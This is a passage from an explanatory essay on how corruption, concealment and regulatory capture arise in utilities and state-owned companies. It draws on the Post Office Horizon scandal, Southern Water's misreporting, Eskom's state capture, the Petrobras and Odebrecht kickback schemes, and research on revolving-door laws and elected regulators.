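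| March 2015 | The chief executive had written about the unsafe witness in 2013 | Her letter stating that the company had no reason to think any prosecution unsafe |
| March 2016 | The chairman had a review by the barrister Jonathan Swift that was highly critical of the prosecutions | A letter on "initial" findings that omitted this criticism |

Many of the Post Office's reasons for withholding information came from lawyers. Its general counsel told the chairman that he could not show the Swift Review to the board or the department, partly because it was legally privileged, as confidential legal advice usually is. The company also cited privilege and data protection when it withheld documents from Second Sight, the forensic accountants it had hired in 2012 under pressure from MPs. In its interim report, Second Sight had said that it had "so far" found no evidence of system-wide problems,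 a provisional finding based on four cases. On that basis, the Post Office claimed that independent investigators had confirmed Horizon's reliability. It ended Second Sight's appointment in 2015.

The officials whose job was to question the Post Office mostly repeated what it told them. Ministers relied on the Shareholder Executive, a unit of corporate finance specialists that later became UK Government Investments, and from 2012 one of its officials sat on the Post Office's board. Shortly before Second Sight's dismissal, an official rewrote a note to the minister, Jo Swinson, to remove a request for her approval of the change. UK Government Investments (2024) concedes that its staff were "at times too trusting" of the company, but denies that any of them deliberately suppressed evidence. The Justice Gap's *Horizon Inquiry sees closing submissions* reports that lawyers for the postmasters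 took a harsher view and named Whitehall as a facilitator.

These officials had worked closely with the company's executives for years, and they treated the principle that ministers should stay out of a public corporation's daily operations as a near-absolute rule. That seems to have been enough to keep them from looking. They do not much resemble Laffont and Tirole's supervisor, who sells his silence. Neither state body describes a bribe, and by the department's account the Post Office never gave the officials the Clarke advice or the Swift Review.

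Extra layers of oversight did not help much, because each relied on what executives had told the layer below. Suppose five overseers each have a 30% chance of finding a fault. If they investigate independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 17%. If all five read the same misleading briefing, and either all see through it or none do, the chance is 70%, the same as with a single overseer. Ministers also had little time to check for themselves, since about a hundred of them share responsibility for 423 agencies and other public bodies.

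Postmasters eventually forced the information out through the courts. About 555 of them joined a group claim, and court disclosure gave them material that ministers had never obtained, including Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. The Post Office aimed partly to make the case too expensive for them to continue, and it kept its owner, the government, informed only on a "need to know" basis. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled for the postmasters in two judgments and likened the company's defence of Horizon to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that went on legal and funding costs. Only large groups whose claims attract commercial backers can afford such a remedy.

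The public inquiry, which heard 298 witnesses in person according to The Independent, has yet to publish its findings on who was to blame. Its chairman announced in July that he would release the remaining five volumes together, after the people he criticises have had a chance to respond (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Detectives are still preparing files for charging decisions (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). To avoid prejudicing the inquiry, the government has also declined a request to publish the briefings that the Shareholder Executive and its successor gave to ministers (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Business and Trade*).

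Taxpayers have paid for both the defence and the redress. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* puts public spending on one law firm that represented the Post Office at £86 million. According to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), claimants had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, and Fujitsu had contributed nothing. A soft budget constraint makes it easier for managers to keep denying a fault, because they do not expect to bear the cost.

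Private ownership might not have prevented the scandal. Fujitsu is a private company, and some of its employees knew about the bugs from the start. A private firm in England can also bring prosecutions and claim legal privilege. Public ownership at least gave MPs a minister to press, and their pressure led to Second Sight's appointment and the Swift Review. But the arm's-length relationship gave ministers and officials a respectable reason to stop asking questions.

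### Commercial confidentiality and self-reported data

The UK Freedom of Information Act does not cover private water and energy companies. Their regulators hold much of the relevant data, but under the Water Industry Act 1991 it is generally a crime to disclose information a regulator has collected about a company unless the company consents or the disclosure serves official duties. In American rate cases, consumer advocates often have to promise confidentiality before they can see a utility's sensitive figures. Private operators can also cite security, because US federal rules restrict access to critical information about energy infrastructure regardless of who owns the infrastructure.

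Firms need some of this protection. Suppliers that learn their rivals' bids may raise their own prices, which the utility's customers would pay for. But a monopoly has no competitor in its area that could exploit knowledge of its costs, so the usual case for keeping those costs secret is weak. Confidentiality agreements for data centres raise a similar question.

A regulator with full access still depends on the firm to produce honest figures. Southern Water, a private company that treats sewage in Kent, Sussex, Hampshire and the Isle of Wight, misreported the performance of its works from 2010 to 2017. English water companies take many of the samples used to judge whether their treated sewage is clean enough. Southern's staff knew the sampling dates in advance, and at some works they avoided failed tests by making sure nothing was flowing when the sampler arrived, for example by taking sewage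 away in tankers.

Staff can hide frequent violations by stopping the flow on only a few sampling days. Suppose a works discharges water that is too dirty on one day in ten, and samplers visit on 12 random days a year. The chance that they catch at least one bad day is about 72%. If staff can stop the flow whenever a visit falls on a bad day, the chance drops to zero, although the water is no cleaner.

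Ofwat, the economic regulator, opened an investigation in 2017. It found that managers had manipulated the sampling, that Southern's internal controls were inadequate, and that the company had avoided penalties for poor performance under Ofwat's price controls. In 2019 Ofwat set a fine of £37.7 million but reduced it to £3 million because Southern agreed to return about £123 million to customers over five years, or at least £61 each. Part of the rebate covered penalties that Southern would have paid earlier if it had reported honestly, and the rest replaced a larger fine.

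The Environment Agency, which enforces pollution law, brought a separate criminal case over illegal sewage discharges between 2010 and 2015. Southern pleaded guilty to 51 offences, and in 2021 a judge fined it £90 million. The agency had struggled to obtain records during its investigation, and a court convicted five Southern employees of obstructing its officers.

Southern had a financial reason to falsify its figures because Ofwat tied the company's revenue to reported performance. A public operator with no money at stake would have less reason to lie about its sewage works, but also less reason to improve them. Public ownership had also created a conflict of interest, because until privatisation in 1989 the regional water authorities both ran the sewage works and enforced the pollution rules. Separating these roles, which a government could have done without selling the works, allowed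 an outside body to prosecute Southern, although the deception still took years to discover.

### Disclosure law that follows powers

A legislature does not have to buy a private operator to require it to disclose information. In 2009 Fish Legal, an organisation that takes legal action for anglers, asked United Utilities and Yorkshire Water for information about sewage discharges. Emily Shirley asked Southern Water about sewer capacity for a proposed development in her village in Kent. Both relied on the Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which implement an EU directive and oblige "public authorities" to release environmental information on request. The companies replied that they were not public authorities, and the Information Commissioner agreed.

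The dispute reached the European Court of Justice, which ruled in 2013 that a private company is a public authority if it meets either of two tests. The first is that national law gives it special powers to perform public services, beyond those that private persons normally have. The second is that a public body controls it so closely that it has no genuine autonomy in how it provides environmental services. In 2015 a British tribunal held that the water companies met the first test, because they could buy land compulsorily, lay pipes through other people's property, make byelaws and ban hosepipe use. They did not meet the second, because the state regulated them but did not control them.

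The test of special powers suits bottlenecks because operators of pipes and wires usually need such powers, whoever owns them. But the regulations cover only environmental information, so a request will seldom reveal managers' pay or the bids for a contract. Companies can also refuse a request if disclosure would harm an investigation or a legitimate commercial interest, though they cannot use the commercial ground to withhold information about emissions.

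The ruling also did not expose Southern's misreporting, which continued for about two more years. Anyone who had asked for the sampling results would have received the same misleading record the regulators had.

### Audit, whistleblowing and publication

Outside auditors can detect false records if they gather some of the evidence themselves and do not depend on the operator. Second Sight depended on the Post Office for its appointment and its documents, and lost both. Swift reported to a chairman who kept the report from his board. UK Government Investments says the board also failed to follow through on a report by the accountants Deloitte. An auditor whom the legislature or regulator appoints, with a legal right to documents and a duty to publish, would be harder to silence. The auditor would also need to check how the records are produced. Comparing Southern's published results with its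 laboratory sheets might have revealed no discrepancy, but an unannounced visit to the works could have exposed the trick.

Employees may know about a deception years before any auditor. Richard Roll, an engineer who had left Fujitsu more than a decade earlier, told the BBC in 2015 that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, and he later gave evidence for the postmasters. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 allows workers who report wrongdoing to claim compensation if their employer punishes them for it. Compensation may come too late to save a career, and the act does not oblige anyone to investigate the report. It also excludes disclosures that are themselves crimes, so it does not protect a worker whose report breaks the Official Secrets Act.

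American law comes closer to the reward for honesty in Laffont and Tirole's model. Under the False Claims Act, a person who brings a case over fraud against the federal government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. Because the reward depends on a loss of government money, an employee who reveals that a private utility has overcharged its customers will not normally qualify.

Publication by default helps people who would not know what to request. Since 2025, English sewerage companies have had to publish an alert within an hour of a storm overflow starting to discharge. The alert gives the time and place but not the volume or contents, and the companies run the monitors themselves. But the prospect of publication can lead managers to keep bad news from one another. According to the Department for Business and Trade, the Post Office's lawyer may have advised against showing the Swift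 Review to the board partly for fear of freedom of information requests.

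## Appointments, patronage and the revolving door

People who owe their posts to a patron have a reason to keep his secrets and decide as he would like. The patron may be a minister who picks the board of a state company, a chief executive who hires its staff, or a governor who picks the commissioners who regulate a private utility. Appointments cost the patron little, because the operator or the state pays the salary. If he picks someone with the right sympathies, he may never have to ask for a favour, and then investigators will find no bargain to prove. If he can also dismiss people, he can replace anyone who disappoints him.

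### How outsiders chose Eskom's leaders

The South African state owns all of Eskom, the country's main electricity company. The minister of public enterprises has the exclusive power to appoint Eskom's directors, according to the State Capture Commission's *Part IV Vol. 3*. The commission, a public inquiry chaired by Raymond Zondo and often called the Zondo Commission, examined how the Gupta family gained influence over state companies under President Jacob Zuma. The family's businesses included computers, newspapers and coal, and one of Zuma's sons was in business with them.

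In December 2014, seven months after Lynne Brown became minister, the cabinet approved 11 non-executive directors for Eskom, only two of whom had sat on the previous board. An official in Brown's department had warned that the proposed members lacked the skills Eskom needed. One new director was married to a cousin of Salim Essa, an associate of the Guptas, and another was married to one of Essa's business associates.

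Brown testified that she did not know Essa and had never spoken to him. Phone records showed eight conversations between her phone and his, lasting 23 minutes in total. Four of these, which made up more than 80% of that time, took place between 24 November and 1 December 2014, while the government was choosing the board. Brown then said she could not recall the calls. The records do not show what the two discussed, but the State Capture Commission concluded that she had lied and was knowingly helping the Guptas.

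Essa also tried to choose the members of the board's committees. He emailed a list to Eskom's chairman, Zola Tsotsi, and asked him to send it to Brown as his own proposal. Tsotsi first told the commission that he had ignored the list. After the commission showed him spelling mistakes that nobody familiar with the directors would have made, such as "Zathembe Xhosa" for Zethembe Khoza, he admitted forwarding it. In March 2015, Essa sent a revised list to Brown's personal assistant. By late May, three of the four people he had proposed for the tender committee, which approved large contracts, were among its four members. Anyone who wanted contracts from Eskom therefore needed three allies on this committee, rather than the six needed for a majority of the full board.

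On 11 March 2015, Brown addressed Eskom's board, and within a day it had suspended four executives, including the chief executive and the finance director. Brown told the directors that she could not instruct them to do this, but two of them testified that her wishes were clear. The day before she addressed the board, Essa had met one of the four, Matshela Koko, to pick possible stand-ins. The commission called Koko's own suspension a ruse. He returned in July, while the other three left with about R18 million between them. Brown then approved the transfer of two executives from Transnet, the state rail and ports company. Brian Molefe became Eskom's chief executive and Anoj Singh its finance chief, both without a competitive process. Essa had told a witness in 2014 that Molefe would get the chief executive's job.

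The State Capture Commission's *Part IV Vol. 4* reports that Eskom, under its new leaders, paid R659 million to Tegeta, a Gupta company, and issued a R1.68 billion guarantee, to help Tegeta buy a coal mine. Executives described the payment as an advance for coal, which the commission called a sham. Between August 2016 and February 2017, Eskom also paid just under R1.6 billion to the consultancy McKinsey and to Trillian, an Essa company that had no contract with Eskom. The commission valued all the Eskom contracts tainted by state capture at R14.7 billion, or about $840 million at the exchange rate of late 2026. At Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, political parties likewise backed directors who went on to take bribes from contractors.

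New leaders caused only some of what went wrong at Eskom. Tegeta had been seeking coal contracts since about 2011, and Eskom's coal buyers had resisted. Koko suspended the head of their division in July 2014, five months before the new board took office. Eskom signed a ten-year, R3.7 billion contract with Tegeta the day before the March 2015 suspensions. Not every decision depended on willing directors, either. In December 2016, the tender committee heard that a legal review supported a settlement with McKinsey, although Eskom had received no such review, so somebody evidently thought that the committee still needed to be misled.

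### Prosecutions and recoveries

The commission could not convict anyone, but it recommended that prosecutors consider charges against Koko, Singh and most of the 2014 board. In late November 2026, Molefe and Singh were still awaiting trial on corruption charges relating to Transnet. A judge rejected their bid to have the case struck from the roll for delay and postponed it to January 2027, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Molefe, Singh lose bid to have multibillion-rand Transnet corruption case struck off* (2026). The Rio Times' *Transnet Fraud Case Survives Delay Bid* (2026) reports that the state's lawyer told the court the accused had requested 22 postponements and the prosecution five.

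The defence blames late access to some 50 terabytes of evidence. Its lawyers say they received it only in December 2025, while prosecutors say this delivery merely authenticated documents they had supplied in 2022, according to Daily Maverick's *Unaccountable 00046* (2026). Molefe and Singh also face charges in a second Transnet case, together with Malusi Gigaba, Brown's predecessor as minister. Prosecutors allege that Gigaba took cash from the Guptas while in office. They hope to be ready for trial by March 2027, according to The Citizen's *More delays in Malusi Gigaba's Transnet corruption case* (2026).

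The cases about Eskom itself have fared no better. Prosecutors lost a similar dispute over delay in their case against Koko, The Rio Times notes. They have also provisionally withdrawn charges against two former managers, Abram Masango and France Hlakudi, over contracts for the Kusile power station, according to UA.News' *Idac provisionally withdraws charges against two former Eskom managers*. Two of their co-accused admitted wrongdoing under a plea agreement, and a court order still freezes assets worth R1.4 billion. Masango was also one of the witnesses who told the commission about Essa's meetings before the suspensions. A defence lawyer could use the charges to attack his credibility, but not to challenge the phone records or the emails.

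Eskom has had more success recovering money. McKinsey agreed to return about R1 billion. Trillian refused, and in March 2020 Eskom obtained a court order to wind the firm up. But whoever controls the board of a state company also controls whether it pursues those who have taken its money. Eskom went to court over these payments only in March 2018, two months after the government appointed a new board. The State Capture Commission found that the 2014 board and senior executives had denied wrongdoing and prevented the company from suing.

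### Jobs for supporters

In the Liberian utilities that Estache and Wren-Lewis describe, loyal managers gave a patron influence over decisions, while low-skilled jobs mainly repaid favours or earned new ones. They blame self-regulation for this patronage, because no outside body could object to the payroll. They give no staffing figures, so the case illustrates the practice but doesn't show what it cost.

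Suppose the council that owns the town grid creates 40 unneeded jobs at $50,000 a year each. The $2 million cost adds $20 a year to the bill of each of the town's 100,000 households, and few will notice. But the 40 families have a strong reason to campaign for the council and to resist a successor who tries to save the money. In the accounts, the patronage will appear only as a large wage bill. The network may also suffer if people who got their jobs through loyalty are less able to maintain it or less willing to report problems.

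Patronage hiring can also happen under private ownership. Under cost-of-service regulation, a private utility can hire a politician's supporters at its customers' expense unless the commission disallows the cost. Under a price cap, its shareholders would bear the cost until the next review, so they would want something in return.

### Two readings of the revolving door

When a private firm owns the bottleneck, outsiders have no say over its board, and the appointments worth influencing are those at the regulator. Some commissioners come from the industry, and some go to work for it afterwards.

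A well-paid job with a utility may be a commissioner's reward for leniency. Nobody has to promise anything, because commissioners can see which of their predecessors found good positions. Alternatively, utilities may hire former commissioners because they understand tariffs and accounts. In that case, the prospect of such a job draws able people into public service and gives them a reason to master the subject while they are there. Both explanations predict that many commissioners will move to the industry, so counting the moves cannot distinguish between them.

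Laws that restrict the jobs officials may take after leaving office offer a better test. If commissioners had been granting high prices in the hope of later jobs, these laws should have made electricity cheaper. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, compared price changes in American states that adopted such laws with changes over the same years in states that had not. Their data run from 1960 to 1996 and include 1,824 state-year observations, 21% of them with a law in force. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, each state's own price trend, fuel costs, income, population and politics.

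This comparison would mislead if states had adopted the laws because their electricity prices were rising. Law and Long found no statistically significant link of that kind, and the laws covered public employees in general and almost never mentioned utility commissioners. But prices were already rising somewhat faster in the states that adopted the laws, so the results depend partly on how well the separate trends correct for this difference.

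The laws slowed the growth of industrial prices for about three years, after which growth returned to its earlier path. They had no effect on residential or commercial prices. Industrial customers already paid the least, an average of 3.65 cents per kilowatt-hour after adjusting for inflation, compared with 6.33 cents for households. Law and Long suggest that the laws weakened the utilities' influence over commissioners, allowing organised industrial customers to exert more. They think the effect faded because commissions must eventually let prices follow costs.

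These results do not support the idea that commissioners' hopes of a job kept prices high across the board. They are weaker evidence that commissioners were never lenient, because a commissioner can also help a utility by approving an unnecessary power station or overlooking poor service, and the effect on prices may come much later. An earlier paper, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011), gives some support to the expertise reading. It reports that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterwards. Reward and expertise may well both play a part, even for the same commissioner.

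The laws on regulators' later jobs do not restrict movement from industry into regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023) quotes Heern, a researcher who has studied the commissioners. He accepts that experience at a utility can give a regulator useful knowledge, but points to studies in which former utility and fossil-fuel employees made more decisions that benefited the industry. These regulators may simply share their former colleagues' beliefs, which a ban on later jobs would not change.

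### Electing the regulator

Voters elect utility commissioners in ten American states, which removes the governor's power of patronage. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain why this might favour consumers. A voter has only one vote for governor and may base it on schools, taxes or crime. A governor who appoints commissioners friendly to the utilities will therefore lose few votes over electricity and may gain the industry's support. In an election for the commission, utility regulation is the main issue, so parties have a reason to nominate candidates who favour consumers.

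To test this, Besley and Coate compared long-run average electricity prices for households, shops and offices, and industry, after allowing for other differences between states. Besley's summary of the work describes a panel of 40 states that kept the same selection method throughout the period, which began in the 1960s. Prices were significantly lower where voters elected the commissioners. *Oust the Louse*, a study of how regulators lose office, reports that elected commissions also passed less of any change in costs through to customers, and calls the evidence convincing. Earlier research had found no consistent pattern.

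States with elected commissions may have had cheap power for other reasons, such as nearby coal or rivers, that the controls missed. Law and Long used the same data and also found lower prices under elected commissioners after controlling for all lasting differences between states. Their estimate depends on the few states that changed how they chose commissioners, since the other states provide no direct evidence of the effect of switching. But states are more likely to adopt elections when cheaper ways of generating power become available, so falling costs may partly explain the switch. Estimates that try to correct for this still show lower prices under elected commissioners.

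In telephone regulation, by contrast, two separate 2004 studies, one by Beard and Ford and the other by de Figueiredo and Edwards, found that rivals paid more to lease an incumbent's lines in states with elected commissioners. Voters see their telephone bills but not the wholesale price of a line, so elected commissioners may have cared more about the bills. The same could happen with any bottleneck whose direct customers are firms.

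Low prices also don't prove that regulation is good. Besley mentions evidence from utilities' credit ratings that elected commissioners squeeze profit margins. This helps customers if the margins contained an information rent, but it could leave them with an ageing network if investors become unwilling to pay for repairs.

Elected commissioners also need campaign money. Floodlight's *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee* found that Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi prohibit utilities from giving directly to commissioners' campaigns, but that contractors, lawyers and political committees close to the utilities still contribute.

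### Rules for boards and regulators

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends in its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (last revised in 2024) that governments nominate directors through transparent, merit-based procedures and let boards appoint and remove the chief executive. A government that ignores this advice faces no penalty.

South Africa already had rules of this kind. Several of Eskom's directors said they had applied after seeing an advertisement, and the ministry had procedures for shortlisting and vetting candidates. But the ministry seems to have skipped these steps for Giovanni Leonardi, who became a director after Brown's assistant obtained his CV from Essa. Brown also approved Molefe's appointment in breach of the ministry's guidelines for choosing chief executives. The State Capture Commission concluded that South Africa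 could not go on appointing the boards and top executives of state companies as it had. A merit procedure is of little use if the minister can depart from it and nobody can stop her.

A nomination panel can supply that power if the minister has to choose from its list. Much then depends on who sits on the panel and what candidates must disclose. Ohio has such a panel for its utility commission. In 2019 the panel shortlisted a lawyer whom the utility FirstEnergy had just paid, and he became the state's chief regulator.

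Staggered terms would have slowed the takeover of Eskom. The government replaced nine of Eskom's 11 directors at once. If about a third of the seats had come up each year, it could have filled only four in the first year and would not have had a majority until the second. The directors who stayed might have refused to suspend the executives, or at least made the reasons public. But Zuma was president for almost nine years, so he had time to wait for a majority.

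Fixed terms protect directors only if the government cannot end them early. Norman Baloyi lost his seat on Eskom's board within six months of his appointment. He was the only director the commission exempted from its finding that the board had breached its duties over the suspensions. The Tennessee Valley Authority's directors have staggered five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed several of them in 2025, and the board lost its quorum. Protection against dismissal would also, however, have made the 2014 Eskom board harder to remove in 2018.

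A cooling-off period temporarily bars former officials from working for the firms they regulated. Suppose a utility job would pay a former commissioner $150,000 a year more than any alternative, for ten years. A one-year ban would reduce the total gain from $1.5 million to $1.35 million. A commissioner who could earn that job by being lenient would still have most of the incentive to do so, which may help explain why Law and Long found so little effect on prices. A longer ban would reduce the gain further but would also deter more candidates. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, find that fewer new candidates run for state legislatures once a state adopts a revolving-door law. Utility commissions could lose more candidates than legislatures do, because the skills that make a good regulator are largely those that utilities pay for. Paying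 former commissioners a salary during the ban would replace some of their lost income, at public expense.

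## Contracts, inflated costs and kickbacks

A manager can take money from an operator by overpaying a supplier who returns part of the excess. Suppose a town council owns the local grid and needs a substation that an honest contractor would build for $5 million. The grid's manager accepts a bid of $5.5 million. The contractor pays him $150,000 and keeps the other $350,000, and the accounts show an ordinary purchase. The town has lost $500,000, more than three times the bribe, so adding up bribes understates the loss from corruption.

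If the regulator lets a private utility recover an inflated cost from its customers, the utility's owners can profit from it openly and may not need a secret payment.

### Petrobras and its contractors

Petrobras is an oil company rather than a network utility, but it dominates refining in Brazil, and the state controls most of its voting shares. In a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2018), Petrobras admitted that its executives and contractors had rigged bids from 2004 to 2012. The contractors typically paid 1% to 3% of a contract's value in bribes, which executives, politicians, political parties and go-betweens shared. The contractors often raised the money by adding fictitious costs, such as consultancy fees, to their projects. By one estimate, the scheme generated over $2 billion for corrupt payments, including roughly $1 billion or more for politicians and parties.

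The Abreu e Lima refinery in north-eastern Brazil involved more than 300 contracts and 950 amendments. Before Petrobras invited bids for two of the refinery's units, its general manager told a contractor how large the units would be and what Petrobras expected to pay. The contractor met its competitors, and the firms agreed that two of them would form a consortium and submit the lowest bid, and that others would get priority for other contracts. The consortium won work worth R$4.67 billion. It paid R$30 million to one division head and a subordinate manager, and another division head told it to pay R$15 million to a political party and R$15 million to himself. These sums total about 1.3% of the contracts' value.

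Four of the division heads who took bribes got their posts through the influence of political parties. The parties wanted more than a share of the kickbacks. In about 2007, a minister who oversaw Petrobras pressed one of the four to deal with a campaign debt of about R$50 million that the minister's party owed to a bank. Petrobras then gave a company affiliated with the bank a contract to run a drilling rig, without competition, although a better-qualified firm was available. Neither of the executives who arranged this took a bribe for it, so checking their bank accounts for unexplained wealth would not have exposed the deal.

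In April 2015, Petrobras (2015) wrote off R$6.2 billion, or $2.1 billion according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrobras reports $2.1 billion write-down after anticorruption probe* (2015). It could not identify the individual overpayments, so it added up every contract it had signed during the scheme with the 27 companies that witnesses had named as cartel members. The contracts came to R$199.6 billion, and Petrobras estimated the overpayments at 3% of that total, the rate given in testimony. Smaller adjustments for other suppliers, depreciation and tax made up the rest of the write-off.

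Petrobras called the result the upper bound of reasonable estimates, but it covers only the bribes. It leaves out any extra profit the contractors kept and the cost of bad projects. In the same accounts, Petrobras cut the value of the Abreu e Lima refinery's second unit and of Comperj, a petrochemical complex near Rio de Janeiro, by R$31 billion, five times the write-off for overpayments. It blamed poor planning, delays, a higher discount rate and weaker growth. But one of the division heads had sped up Comperj in return for bribes, so Petrobras sometimes began buying before it had adequate designs. Some of the poor planning may therefore have resulted from the corruption, but how much is unknown.

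### How Odebrecht won and enlarged its contracts

The Lava Jato (Car Wash) police investigation, which exposed the Petrobras cartel, also uncovered a separate scheme by the construction group Odebrecht. From 2006, Odebrecht had a department for paying bribes, with its own secret accounts and messaging system. *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* (Campos, Engel and colleagues, 2021) used court records and press investigations to study 88 Odebrecht projects in eight Latin American countries outside Brazil, and found evidence of bribes in 62.

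In 46 of these 62 projects, Odebrecht paid to skew the tender in its favour. It often did this through the technical score, which leaves more room for judgement than the price. The tender for the first section of Lima's metro weighted the technical score at 70% and the price at 30%, and the rules barred bids below 90% of an official reference price. The firm with the highest technical score could therefore bid the minimum, and no rival could beat it. Odebrecht agreed to pay a vice-minister $1.4 million and received a score of 100, against 99.25 for its only remaining rival. For the second section, the vice-minister asked for $6.7 million. Both finalists bid the minimum this time, so the technical score decided the winner.

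Other officials wrote entry requirements that Odebrecht's competitors could not meet. In the tender for an airport in Rio de Janeiro, Odebrecht paid the head of the state airports agency and three board members $3.8 million to add financial conditions that excluded six of the 12 bidders. The other six belonged to a cartel that Odebrecht led.

In 30 of the 62 projects, Odebrecht paid bribes for better terms after it had won the contract. Renegotiation was useful because controls were weaker at that stage. When Odebrecht asked the governor of Callao, in Peru, to raise the reference price for a coastal road, he replied that the finance ministry would never agree but promised to increase the contract's value later. Eight renegotiations raised the value from $106 million to $161 million. In the Dominican Republic, Odebrecht bribed an executive of the state electricity corporation to add a separate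 $88 million road to a contract for a hydroelectric plant, so no other firm could bid for the road.

Campos and colleagues then compared how much costs rose after the contracts were signed. A weighted average gives large projects more influence than a simple average, which counts each project equally.

| Projects | Average | No evidence of bribes | Evidence of bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight countries, 88 projects | Weighted | 5.6% | 70.8% |
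| Eight countries, 88 projects | Simple | 16.3% | 59.1% |
| Eight countries, counting only bribes in legal records | Weighted | 10.9% | 84.9% |
| Brazil, 105 projects | Weighted | 4.1% | 18.9% |
| Brazil, 105 projects | Simple | 6.2% | 24.5% |

The first row, in which costs rose about 12 times as much with bribes, is the least typical. The total cost of six projects in Argentina, five of them with bribes, rose from $4.1 billion to $13.3 billion, over half of the total increase in the eight countries. The study's country totals suggest that, without Argentina, the costs of bribed projects would have risen by roughly a third. In the simple averages, the costs of bribed projects rose about four times as much as those of other projects.

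Even that gap does not measure overcharging. Some of the extra money bought additional works, such as the Dominican road. Odebrecht may also have paid bribes mainly on badly designed projects, whose costs would have risen anyway, and investigators may have looked harder at projects whose costs had risen sharply. Still, the individual cases show officials granting renegotiations in return for bribes, so these explanations are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

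The bribes came to less than 1% of the final cost of the projects concerned, and they brought Odebrecht a profit of only about 2% of that cost. Campos and colleagues suggest that competition forced it to bid below its expected costs and recover the difference in renegotiation. On this view, the ability to bribe officials won Odebrecht more contracts without making each one very profitable. Honest firms, which had to bid what the work would cost, would have lost to it even in tenders that nobody had rigged. Odebrecht rose from 31st to sixth among the world's construction companies between 2003 and 2016.

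### The annulled evidence

Because a corrupt contract looks much like any other, prosecutors rely heavily on confessions and secret ledgers. In September 2023, Brazilian Supreme Court justice Dias Toffoli ruled that all evidence from Odebrecht's leniency agreement was unusable, including files from the two computer systems its bribery department used. According to Gazeta's *Toffoli afirma que prisão de Lula na Lava Jato foi 'armação'*, he held that Sergio Moro, the judge in Curitiba who tried the main cases, had colluded with the prosecutors. Moro replied that criminals had confessed and that Petrobras had recovered more than R$6 billion. The Supreme Court had already annulled President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's convictions in 2021, ruling that the Curitiba court had no jurisdiction over his cases.

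In 2024, Toffoli annulled everything that court had done against Marcelo Odebrecht, the group's former chief executive, who had received a 19-year sentence. A majority of a five-judge panel upheld the annulment but kept his plea agreement valid and let the cases continue in another court, according to Gazeta's *2ª Turma do STF tem maioria para anular atos da Lava Jato*. Brasil 247's *Toffoli confirma decisão que anulou atos da Lava Jato contra Alberto Youssef* reports that a similar annulment for Youssef, a black-market money dealer, is final because prosecutors missed the deadline to appeal, though his plea agreement also stands.

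The rulings also affect other countries. In August 2026, Toffoli annulled evidence that Brazil had sent to Peru about Alejandro Toledo, a former Peruvian president serving 20 years for taking bribes from Odebrecht (Gullino, *Toffoli anula provas da Odebrecht contra mais um ex-presidente do Peru*, 2026). The order will not take effect immediately, because Brazil's justice minister must first notify Peru, according to Latina Noticias (*Desde Brasil ordenan anular pruebas enviadas al Perú sobre presuntos sobornos*, 2026). In September, the campaign group Transparency International asked the OECD to press the Supreme Court over the annulments (Freitas, *Transparência Internacional tenta reverter anulação de provas da Odebrecht*, 2026).

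These decisions concern whether the defendants had a fair trial and do not establish that nobody paid bribes. Petrobras and Odebrecht both made admissions to American prosecutors, which a Brazilian court cannot annul. But people who confess in return for leniency have a reason to tell prosecutors what they want to hear. The 3% in Petrobras's write-off and many details of the Odebrecht study came from such testimony, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

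### A promised job in Los Angeles

Kickbacks also occur in rich countries with experienced prosecutors. In 2013, a new billing system at the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power sent inaccurate bills to hundreds of thousands of customers. The city hired Paul Paradis, a New York lawyer, to sue the system's supplier, although it knew he also represented a customer with a claim against the utility. Paradis then set up a company, Aventador, to repair the system.

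In June 2017, after lobbying by its general manager, David Wright, the utility's board gave Aventador a three-year, $30 million contract without inviting other bids. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Head of LADWP Sentenced to Six Years in Federal Prison*, Paradis had secretly promised to make Wright Aventador's chief executive when he retired, with a salary of $1 million a year and a company car. Because the deal didn't require paying Wright while he was in office, an audit of his finances might not have revealed it. The promise of a later job can influence the head of a public utility as well as the regulator of a private one.

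The directors had a seemingly independent report stating that the utility could not meet its obligations without Aventador. It came from a monitor provided for in a court settlement over the bills, but Paradis had ghostwritten it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former New York Lawyer Sentenced to Nearly 3 Years in Prison*.

Competitive bidding would have helped only if someone honest had run it. David Alexander, the utility's head of cyber risk, steered a $17 million contract from a group of municipal utilities to the same company by influencing who sat on the scoring committee and showing members his own confidential scores. For a further contract, worth $82.5 million, he let Paradis edit the request for bids, which would have put more than a dozen other suppliers at a disadvantage. He too expected a job. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former LADWP Executive Sentenced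 to Four Years in Federal Prison* reports that he was formally convicted of lying to the FBI about it.

### Costs that customers repay

Employees of a private utility can take kickbacks too. Under cost-of-service regulation, customers repay whatever costs the commission accepts, so shareholders have less reason to catch kickbacks than they would under a price cap. Shareholders can gain more from lawful ways of raising costs.

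One of these is the Averch-Johnson effect. A utility under rate-of-return regulation recovers its operating costs without a profit but earns a return on its assets. Suppose the commission allows a 9% return when investors would accept 7%. Every $100 the firm adds to its asset base then earns its shareholders $2 a year more than they require.

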